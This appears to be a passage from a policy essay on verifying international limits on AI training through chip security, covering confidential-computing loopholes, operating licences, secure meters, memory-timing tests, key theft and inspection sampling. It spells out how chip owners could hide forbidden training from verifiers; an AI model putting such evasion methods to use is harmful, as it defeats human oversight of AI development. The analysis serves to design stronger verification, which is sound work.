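Modern cards are much better, but evaluators can miss flaws for a long time. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a weakness in the cryptographic software of security chips made by Infineon, one of the largest suppliers. With physical possession of a device and roughly €10,000 of equipment, Roche could recover a secret key from the device's electromagnetic signals. The flaw had been there for 14 years, through about 80 certifications at the highest level. The case shows that a cheap chip carried by millions of people can go 14 years without a published attack, but also that its certificates can be wrong for all that time.

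Banks can tolerate such failures because a card's key protects only one account. They watch for unusual spending, cancel stolen cards and replace the rest every few years. A verifier could also cancel a GPU's key, but only after learning that someone had taken it.

Smart cards are also easier to protect than GPUs. The whole device fits on a small chip that needs almost no power. It can use its limited computing capacity to protect itself, because users don't mind if a payment takes a tenth of a second longer.

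### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Games consoles are closer to GPUs in complexity, and hobbyists have broken most of them. Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in November 2013, on the assumption that its owners would attack it. Pure Xbox (2026) describes a 2019 talk by Tony Chen, one of the console's security engineers, on how the team had improved on earlier consoles. Chen said the team wanted a physical attack to cost a player more than the price of about ten games, or roughly $600, because someone who would spend less than that on games had no reason to pay more to pirate them.

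The Xbox One's hardware defences withstood attack for more than 12 years. In March 2026, at the RE//verse security conference, Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss, which TechSpot describes as the first public, reproducible breach of those defences. It uses two voltage disturbances against the boot ROM, the read-only code that starts the console. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* notes that the console had layered defences and that nobody had compromised its boot ROM before.

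Microsoft can't patch read-only code, so the original consoles will stay vulnerable. The Daily Perspective's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026) reports that the attack works only on models from 2013, not on the later One S and One X. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls the attack too complex for widespread use. By Chen's standard, the design may still be succeeding, since it was meant to make piracy uneconomic, not to keep every researcher out forever.

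So a mass-produced chip can resist its owners for a long time. Twelve years is about four times the service life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI chip. If a GPU designed with the same care resisted attack for a third as long, most owners would have replaced it before anyone broke it. Anyone who claims that physical possession always defeats chip security has to explain this case. Saying that owners will break the chip eventually is a weak answer when it will be obsolete in three years.

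But the Xbox One faced weak opponents with modest motives. Microsoft let owners run their own software in a developer mode, which removed one of the usual reasons to break a console, and many Xbox One games were also available on PCs. Petrie's hypothetical $1 billion project could spend up to $100,000 on each chip, about 167 times Chen's target. The public record also covers only attacks that someone chose to announce, as Gaasedelen did with Bliss in an hour-long talk. A state that had broken a rival's AI chips would have strong reason to keep it secret.

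## What owners can do with the host software and the network

An owner may be able to break a rule without attacking a chip. People who would build on today's chips and people who want new hardware disagree about how much this matters, because some features of existing chips work only while the owner uses them.

A vendor's promises about a TEE apply only to what runs inside it, and the owner decides what runs there. A tenant can withhold its data unless the owner uses the TEE, but a verifier has no data to withhold. The owner can therefore opt out of a rule that depends on a TEE by not using the TEE. The owner can't opt out of a rule built into the firmware already on the chip, because secure boot runs at every start.

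### Four ways round a working TEE

The owner's simplest option is to switch confidential mode off and reset the GPU. A company could run an approved model in confidential mode for 16 hours a day and train a forbidden one with the mode off for the other eight. Every report it sent would be true, because a report describes the GPU only at the time of signing. The GPU also wipes its memory to protect tenants, so an inspector who arrived afterwards would find no trace of the training there.

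Even with the mode on, the owner can start the second, unmonitored virtual machine that Gloria Z describes. The hardware isolates the two machines, as cloud customers want, so the first one's report cannot reveal the second. The owner can also move a GPU between virtual machines, which Gu and colleagues list among the host's powers. The first machine's data stay safe, but its report doesn't cover what the GPU does next.

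The owner can also refuse updates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust products, or about one a week. The GPU's protection depends on the processor's, so an owner could keep an H100 fully updated and still exploit an old flaw in the processor next to it.

A report normally names the firmware version, and Gloria Z would treat older versions as insecure as soon as a fix is available. This policy would be hard on honest owners, who need time to test new firmware before installing it on thousands of machines. If a product had only 26 flaws a year and owners got two weeks to install each fix, an average of one known flaw would be open at any time. Many flaws would not help an owner deceive a verifier, but one that exposed the signing key would let the owner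 claim to have the new version without installing it.

Finally, the owner can cut the chip off from the verifier and from any clock the verifier trusts. A GPU can count its own clock cycles, but it ordinarily gets the date from the host, which the owner controls. If a licence is valid until 31 March, the owner of an isolated chip could keep using it after that date by setting the host's date back to February. O'Gara and colleagues discuss adding a secure real-time clock to the chip. The clock would have to correct for temperature and pressure, and keep accurate time even if the owner tried to slow it down by changing either one or interfering with its power.

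Fresh random numbers, as used in reply-time checks and Petrie's alternative licence, show that a message is recent without a clock on the chip. But both methods need messages to get through, and the owner can block them because he or she controls the cable.

### How small the gap has to be

Gloria Z calculates that an owner who hides 1 percent of 10,000 GPUs would reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. The table extends this calculation to other shares of hidden GPUs. Its last column assumes that the GPUs run at 40 percent of their peak speed, which is closer to their speed in large training runs.

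| Share of computing hidden | Equivalent in GPUs | Time to 10²⁴ at peak speed | Time at 40 percent of peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 percent | 10,000 | 28 hours | 69 hours |
| 10 percent | 1,000 | 12 days | 29 days |
| 1 percent | 100 | 116 days | 289 days |
| 0.3 percent | 30 | 386 days | 2.6 years |

To be sure that the owner stays below the limit for a year, the verifier has to account for about 99.7 percent of the computation the 10,000 GPUs could do. If the owner has 100,000 GPUs, that rises to 99.97 percent. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, since at 10²⁵ operations the owner of 10,000 GPUs could hide 3 percent of them for a year without reaching it.

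The company that switches confidential mode off for eight hours each night hides a third of its computing. At peak speed, the hidden computing would pass 10²⁴ operations on the fourth night.

### Failing open and failing closed

Most monitoring fails open, as a location check does. If the owner unplugs the network cable, the monitor stops reporting. The verifier can tell that the reports have stopped, but the owner can still use the GPU.

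An operating licence fails closed, so cutting the connection, which would hide work from a monitor, costs the owner its computing.

Disconnected GPUs would keep working until their licences expired, though. With a monthly licence, 10,000 of them could run for up to 30 days and perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 26 times the limit of 10²⁴. Licences would have to last about a day to keep a single disconnection below the limit. A monthly licence is still useful against smuggling, where the aim is to make a chip a poor investment, but it cannot enforce a limit that the data centre could reach in 28 hours.

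In RAND's version of the licence, as Ansari describes it, a GPU falls back to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. Ten thousand of these slowed GPUs would together still perform 10¹⁷ operations a second, the same as 100 GPUs at full speed, and would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the same 116 days. Training on such slow chips would be awkward and would waste a lot of electricity, but enforcing that limit would still require stopping expired GPUs completely or slowing them much further.

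### The price of failing closed

Short licences make network outages more disruptive. If 10,000 GPUs each renewed a one-day licence at the last moment, with renewals spread evenly, the first GPU would stop about nine seconds after the network failed. Losing that one GPU could interrupt a training run that used all of them. If each GPU instead renewed halfway through its licence, the data centre could get through a 12-hour outage. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much computing each licence should allow, since smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals.

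Licensing is harder at isolated sites. Many developers want to disconnect their most sensitive clusters from outside networks so that nobody can steal their models, and O'Gara and colleagues think governance mechanisms should accommodate this where possible. Somebody can carry a monthly licence in on a memory stick. But if each chip must make a fresh request for a daily licence, somebody must also carry data out every day, which the isolation was meant to prevent.

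Owners would also depend on whoever issues the licences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests reducing that dependence by having a small set of the owner's own chips approve licences, while the verifier monitors all communication with them. The owner could always license its GPUs, but the verifier would know whenever it did. Keeping spare approving chips somewhere very secure would protect the owner against sabotage.

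This arrangement cannot stop an owner who openly breaks the rules. That may be acceptable in a treaty between rivals, because neither side is likely to let the other switch off its computers. The arrangement would be useless for smuggled chips, because their owner would approve its own licences.

### Requiring a report from every chip

One remedy for incomplete reporting is to require every registered chip to attest that it is running approved software, so that a missing report counts against the owner. This alone wouldn't stop the owner from changing modes between reports.

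*Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines a stricter version based on permanent secure boot. Every chip would have to run system software that signs a certificate for each job, so the owner could not switch to an unreported mode. The chip would also store a count of its certificates that can only go up. If it had issued 42 and the owner handed over 41, the verifier would know that one was missing. If the verifier did not confirm receipt of the certificates within a set time, the chip would limit its own functions. O'Gara and colleagues mention a related option, a chip that can run programs only inside its TEE.

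Developers have released a limited, open-source version of the certificates, but the complete system exists only as an outline. One unsolved problem is how the system software would detect model weights that the owner had disguised.

Together, the certificates must also account for the data centre's whole capacity. In the version Petrie and colleagues propose for FlexHEG, a developer would show this from its declared jobs, and the guarantee processors would confirm which chips had been idle or switched off.

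The sums are inexact. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. A developer might describe a run as 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is five times MIRI's limit, so a developer could hide a forbidden run in it and attribute the gap to repeated operations. Counting the hours each chip spent on each job avoids this ambiguity, but the verifier then has to know how long the job should have taken.

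A dishonest owner can widen the discrepancy by exaggerating its declared work. It could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit a program full of unnecessary calculations and skip them when running it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests limiting repeated jobs and checking programs for padding, and considers padding harder to catch. Rerunning samples of the work would catch many false results but not padding, because skipping the unnecessary calculations doesn't change the program's result.

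### Counting operations on the chip

A counter that recorded all of a chip's work would make it much harder to hide a second virtual machine or a night of work done with confidential mode off. The counters in today's GPUs are unsuitable because engineers designed them for finding faults and improving performance. Users can reset them, and according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), a host with enough privileges can also forge or suppress their readings.

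O'Gara and colleagues say that the owner must not be able to reset a secure meter, and that the meter's total must survive a loss of power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow and wears out too quickly to record every operation. They suggest saving the total about once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough charge for one last save when the power fails.

Without the capacitor, an owner could remove 59 minutes of work from the record by cutting the power after 59 minutes, then restart the chip and do it again. The designers could instead make the meter add an hour's work to its total at every start. That would defeat the trick, but a chip that restarted once a week would have up to one unexplained hour in 168, or 0.6 percent. This is about twice the gap that the verifier can tolerate with 10,000 GPUs.

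The meter also has to count the right things. Chips can do fast matrix multiplication with whole numbers, so a meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss some AI work. Clock cycles are simpler to count and harder to avoid, but they show only that the chip was running. Detailed counts can also leak secrets. Gloria Z cites an attack called CounterSEVeillance, which used performance counters to infer data inside a TEE. A signed daily total would reveal much less than a reading every millisecond.

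With one-day licences, an owner could disconnect its data centre for a day, blame a broken cable, reconnect, and repeat this each month until it had finished a forbidden run. A secure meter would fix this weakness if each chip had to send its meter's total before getting another licence, because the first day's work would show up as soon as the owner reconnected.

Ansari says nobody has a working prototype of such a meter, and considers adapted versions of the existing counters the weakest option against a hostile owner. Measurements from outside the chip are further along. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests one method on an Nvidia H200, including when training is hidden alongside declared work.

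### Timing a chip's memory

Monfared and colleagues tested memory challenges on an H100 GPU. They filled 60 gigabytes of its memory with random data. At unpredictable times, they sent the GPU a fresh random number and asked for a result that it could compute quickly only by reading that data from its own memory. In 550 measurements, the GPU took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the server's main memory. That difference is far larger than the ordinary variation in delay on a good network connection, so the verifier would not have to be in the building.

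They then ran language models on the same GPU. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, needed so much memory that part of the random data moved to the server, and the slower replies revealed the move. The test used little extra power and barely slowed the smaller models.

The test's main drawback is that it takes up memory. If it fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, an honest owner has 20 left for useful work. The test therefore suits GPUs that the owner claims are idle, such as 300 that have supposedly been unused for a week. For busy GPUs, the version that uses the approved model's own weights takes up no extra memory, but the verifier would have to know that the owner wasn't also using that model for something else, such as further training.

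An owner might try moving the random data out for a few seconds after each challenge and putting it back before the next. In the experiment, the next challenge came at a random moment within 120 seconds, so an owner who kept the data out for the first ten seconds each time would have a one-in-twelve chance of being caught in each round. With about 60 rounds an hour, the chance of going an hour without being caught would be about half a percent.

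That calculation treats a single slow reply as proof of cheating. Monfared and colleagues have not measured how often an honest owner's GPU would reply too slowly, or a cheating owner's GPU fast enough to pass, and they describe their results as indications of use, not proof. They also placed the data themselves, so nobody has yet tried the test against an owner who adapts to it.

In tests on an H100 and an older T4, continuous puzzles took longer to solve when a language model was using the same GPU. The puzzles measure activity more directly, but they use power all the time and slow down legitimate work.

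The memory test doesn't establish which GPU replied, and Monfared and colleagues accept that another GPU of the same model could answer instead. But if each registered GPU had its own random data, answering for 10,000 of them would take the memory of 10,000 GPUs, so the owner would gain from substituting GPUs only if it had unregistered ones.

A verifier can't challenge a GPU it doesn't know about, or notice that its reports are missing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording the traffic in and out of a known cluster, and leaves undeclared computing elsewhere out of scope. Only a licence check built into such a GPU would still restrict its owner. To keep using 100 unregistered GPUs, the owner would have to defeat the check on each one or steal the key that signs the licences.

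## How many chips an owner would have to break, and whether it would show

An owner with 100 unregistered GPUs could defeat the licence check on each one separately, or steal one key that unlocks them all. People who disagree about whether a breakable chip is still useful often have different attacks in mind. Petrie accepts some weakness to laboratory attacks if each chip has to be broken separately. Rohlf wants a nearly perfect control, because one bug can unlock every chip that shares it.

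### The first chip and the next 10,000

Laboratories that certify smart cards rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, assumes that one attacker works out the method and writes down every step, and another follows the instructions on a different card. In a sample rating from Thiebeauld (2015), an expert with closely guarded design information takes up to a month to steal an encryption key the first time, after which someone less skilled can repeat the theft in under a day using public information.

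In 2010 the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky broke into a type of security chip found in many PCs. Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) reports that this took six months and that the reverse engineering would have cost about $200,000 commercially. After that, he could get into a chip in six or seven hours. According to CBS News, he said the technique would work on the manufacturer's whole family of chips with the same design.

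For an owner, an attack is worth the money if

*fixed cost + (cost per chip × number of chips) < value of the forbidden use.*

Suppose a company has smuggled H100s that need an operating licence it can't get. An H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2023, so assume that unlocking one is worth that much. Nobody has published the cost of an attack that bypasses the licence, so assume it takes $50 million to find and $5,000 to repeat on each chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips would then cost $100 million and yield hardware worth $300 million. The company would break even at 2,000 chips.

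Doubling the fixed cost would raise the break-even point to 4,000 chips, which wouldn't stop this company. Raising the cost per chip to $30,000 would make the attack lose money at any scale. If the attack destroyed a third of the chips, the average gain per chip would fall from $25,000 to $15,000, and the company would need about 3,300 chips to break even.

A state might pay much more for a forbidden model than the price of the chips suggests. Petrie's hypothetical project can spend $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of an H100, which makes sense only if it can't buy unlocked chips elsewhere. A government could also spread the fixed cost by paying for one laboratory and giving the results to every company in the country, whereas ENISA notes that rival criminals may not share their methods.

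### How far each attack spreads

| Attack | Cost of the next chip | What limits it | What an inspector might find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening a chip to probe or edit it | Hours of laboratory work, and some ruined chips | Machines and skilled staff | Damage to the package or circuits |
| A software flaw that every unit shares | Almost nothing | An update, unless the flaw is in read-only code | Perhaps altered software, but no physical damage |
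| A stolen key that signs reports or licences | Nothing, if the verifier accepts that key for any chip | Revocation, once somebody notices | Nothing on the other chips |
| A back door planted in production | Nothing | Checks on the design and the factory | Possibly nothing, even under a microscope |

The number of chips an owner would have to break with the memory attacks of 2025 depends on the verifier. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap, one of these attacks, took less than 45 minutes to obtain a signing key. One such key is enough if the verifier accepts attestation reports from any genuine Intel processor. A stricter verifier could register a key for each server, and the owner would then have to repeat the attack on each one.

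Extracting a key from every server may not add much work. If the 10,000 GPUs are in servers of eight, there are 1,250 servers. At 45 minutes per server, one technician could extract all the keys in about 940 hours, or roughly six months of ordinary working days. WireTap worked on an older type of memory than H100 servers use, so the time could differ, but it would have to be far longer to be a serious obstacle for a company of this size.

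Production attacks are hard to find by sampling. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) analysed public electron-microscope images of four chips, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Chip designers assemble circuits from a library of standard cells, and every library in the study had cells that did different jobs but looked the same from the back of the chip. Most were opposites, such as one cell that passes a signal on and another that inverts it.

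They used these lookalikes to design a back door for Ibex, an open-source processor core, that gives a program privileges it shouldn't have. One person with access to the production files could make the swap alone. Petrie proposes to catch production back doors by taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips, but the images would not have revealed this one.

More expensive imaging might distinguish some of the cells. A cheaper option is to leave the ambiguous cells out of the design, which Dorschel and colleagues expect would take up very little extra space and barely slow the chip. A factory could still make subtler changes, which they did not study. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the available defences and found none sufficient alone. They recommend combining several and concentrating on the chips where a successful attack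 would do the most harm.

### Cancelling a stolen key

The damage from a stolen key depends on how many devices share it. Google (2019) required makers of newer Android phones to install attestation keys issued in batches, and said it must immediately revoke any key it suspects an attacker has extracted. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how revoking a shared key also makes many honest phones fail their checks.

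Nvidia gives each GPU its own key, so it could revoke one without affecting the others. If the verifier knew which key belonged to which GPU, the owner would have to extract 100 keys to forge reports for 1 percent of the GPUs in the 10,000-GPU data centre, so the work would again grow with the number of chips.

Revocation works only if somebody notices that a key has been stolen and tells everyone who checks reports. After the TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that produced false reports with a genuine Intel key, Intel updated its revocation lists so that the reports would fail verification. It warned that the checking tool supplied with the bot used an old list and would still accept them. This was an easy case for Intel because the researchers had announced what they were doing.

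ENISA considers a card whose keys the bank deactivates within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week is then useless, although an attack on a key shared by the whole system may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. This protection relies on the cardholder to report the loss, but a GPU owner who extracts a key has no loss to report and good reason to keep the extraction secret.

A verifier might notice if two machines used the same key at once, or if one GPU reported more work than it could do. An owner who uses each stolen key only to sign false reports about the GPU it came from would avoid both mistakes. The verifier might then learn of the theft only through an inspection, a check on the reported work or an employee who talks.

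Petrie suggests using a different licence key for each batch of chips, so that someone who steals one key can unlock only that batch. But the embedded off-switch has the regulator's public key fixed in its wiring, so a stolen licence key would work for as long as the chips did, unless the designers had included a spare key and a way to retire the old one.

### Whether laboratory attacks scale

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers and sets a different standard for the third.

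| Attacker | Likely methods | What the defence has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies avoiding fees or reports | Altered firmware, disguised work, flaws in the licence check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded groups in countries that tolerate them | Voltage disturbances, or reading keys from power use and radio emissions | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| States | Opening, probing and editing chips; back doors in production | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

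Ansari argues that the laboratory attacks available to states "do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of chips individually is economically implausible. The passage gives no cost estimate. At Tarnovsky's rate of seven hours a chip, 10,000 chips would take 70,000 hours. Eight machines running day and night could do that in a year, which many states could afford.

jonathan h estimated that editing a chip would probably cost less than $1,000, based on what universities charge to rent the equipment. For 10,000 chips that comes to less than $10 million, about 3 percent of what the chips cost. TamperSec sells protection against exactly this kind of editing, so the estimate comes from someone with an interest in its being low. Neither figure comes from an H100, either. Tarnovsky's chip was far simpler, and an edited GPU would have to survive months of hot, heavy work afterwards.

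Still, these figures suggest that "implausible" is too strong for a chip that a single edit could free. The claim is more convincing for a chip with 10,000 embedded off-switches. If the owner had to disable 5,000 of them at an hour each, one chip would occupy a machine for about seven months. At $100 an hour, near the bottom of the rental range, that would cost $500,000 a chip, or $5 billion for 10,000 chips. Petrie's $1 billion project couldn't cover that, though the people running it might look for an unguarded route that avoided most of the edits.

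Ansari expects the second tier's physical attacks to be selective as well, but automation could change that. If a voltage disturbance took 28 hours on average to succeed, as in the earlier example, 100 automated rigs would compromise 10,000 chips in about four months. One success per chip would be enough if the change were permanent, as with the fuses that Kate set. If the disturbance only got false firmware past secure boot, the owner would have to repeat it after every restart, probably with a rig attached to each chip.

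### Rules that fail when a few devices do

To escape an operating licence, an owner has to break the security on every chip it intends to use. Some other rules can be defeated by breaking far fewer. One proposal would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, to keep an owner from assembling a cluster large enough for a forbidden training run. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could get round this limit by compromising a small number of devices.

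The owner would give each permitted cluster the same model but different training data. Each cluster computes changes to its copy, and the clusters periodically average these changes to keep the copies alike. Only the averages have to cross the forbidden boundary, and a compromised device in each cluster can carry them.

Suppose clusters are limited to 1,000 chips and the owner of 10,000 splits them into ten clusters. If one broken device per cluster is enough to bridge them, the owner has to break ten devices. At $100,000 each, that costs $1 million, compared with $1 billion for breaking all 10,000. The bridges would slow training, perhaps badly, but methods that communicate less often reduce the slowdown. A device that is too expensive to break in bulk may therefore do little to enforce a limit on cluster size.

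### What 300 inspections would find

Physical inspection has to cover only part of a large fleet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch smuggling, because a frontier training run needs so many chips. The same reasoning applies to tampering. If a fraction *f* of the chips is altered and inspection always reveals it, the chance that *n* random inspections find at least one is

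*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.*

If 1 percent of the chips have been altered, 300 random inspections have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent, chance of finding at least one. That chance depends on the share of chips the owner has altered and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so 300 inspections do about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. Rules that a few broken devices can defeat are therefore the hardest to protect by sampling. The ten bridges in the last example are only 0.1 percent of the chips, and 300 inspections would have about a 26 percent chance of finding one.

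Inspectors will sometimes miss an altered chip they examine. If they recognise a fraction *d* of altered chips, *f* in the formula becomes *f × d*. The table keeps the altered share at 1 percent.

| Altered chips that inspectors recognise | Chance that 300 inspections catch one | Inspections needed for 95 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 95 percent | About 300 |
| Half | 78 percent | About 600 |
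| One in ten | 26 percent | About 3,000 |
| None | 0 | No number is enough |

The middle rows assume that inspectors miss chips at random. If inspectors don't know what an attack looks like, they will miss every chip altered that way, and the last row applies. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum discussion about finding back doors, suggests slipping altered chips into the sample to see whether the inspectors report them. This would expose lazy inspectors and give a rough value for *d*, but only for attacks the people preparing the test had thought of.

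*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is optimistic about *d*, arguing that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that would be almost impossible to hide, especially if the packaging is tamper-evident. The later memory attacks weaken that argument, because an owner can insert an interposer into a memory socket and remove it without marking the processor whose key it helped to steal. Inspection is most useful against invasive attacks, which already cost the most to repeat. To catch an owner using an interposer, the verifier would need evidence that somebody had opened the server, and ordinary seals have a poor record of providing it.

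*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates checking chips for tampering as easy only "if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with", and today's GPUs are not tamper-evident.

The owner may also try to control what the inspector sees. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors choose chips by identifier at short notice and the owner then provide access to them. An identifier on a label isn't enough to verify a chip. Avellar describes a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly put the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers to replace machines already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection.

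Avellar recommends testing that the equipment works and checking the credentials of the people who show inspectors round. Avellar also proposes telling an owner at short notice to return particular chips, which would also let a laboratory examine them. The owner could claim that a chosen chip had failed and been scrapped, so the verifier would have to require owners to keep failed chips until it has seen them.

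Inspecting 300 chips looks manageable. *Chinchilla* assumes one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 300 would take less than four months. In its scheme, inspectors also look for evidence of forbidden training. Each chip saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random times, about once every ten days, and inspectors compare the fingerprints with the owner's training records.

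To perform 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, an owner needs at least 386 H100s running at full speed. By *Chinchilla*'s formula, inspecting 62 of the 10,000 chips each month would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run that exceeded the permitted total by that much. Spreading the run over more months would barely help the owner, because it would take fewer chips but give inspectors more chances to pick each one. These inspections depend on fingerprints that existing GPUs don't save, and an owner who defeated a chip's firmware could stop it from saving them. Inspectors would then have to look for signs of tampering again.

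### Who minds being caught

Deterring a covert cheat can take far fewer inspections than catching one with 95 percent certainty. In the earlier example, where a state would lose 20 times what it hoped to gain if exposed, any chance of detection above 5 percent was enough to deter it. If the state has altered 1 percent of its chips and inspectors recognise every altered chip they check, six random inspections give them that chance. If they recognise only one in ten, they need 52. If the state would lose only one and a half times the gain, the chance of detection has to exceed two-thirds, which takes 110 inspections even if inspectors recognise every altered chip they check.

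These calculations depend on the state's own estimate of its chances of being caught. A government that believes its method leaves no trace will ignore the inspections, even if that belief is wrong. The verifier therefore has a reason to publish some evidence of what its inspectors can detect, although every published detail also helps an attacker prepare.

Inspections don't deter an owner that cheats openly, because it has nothing to lose by being found out. It is deterred only if unlocking the chips would cost more than it would gain by using them. A state that leaves a treaty may already have paid the fixed cost of unlocking in secret, while it was still admitting inspectors and leaving its deployed chips alone. When it withdraws, it has to pay only the cost per chip.
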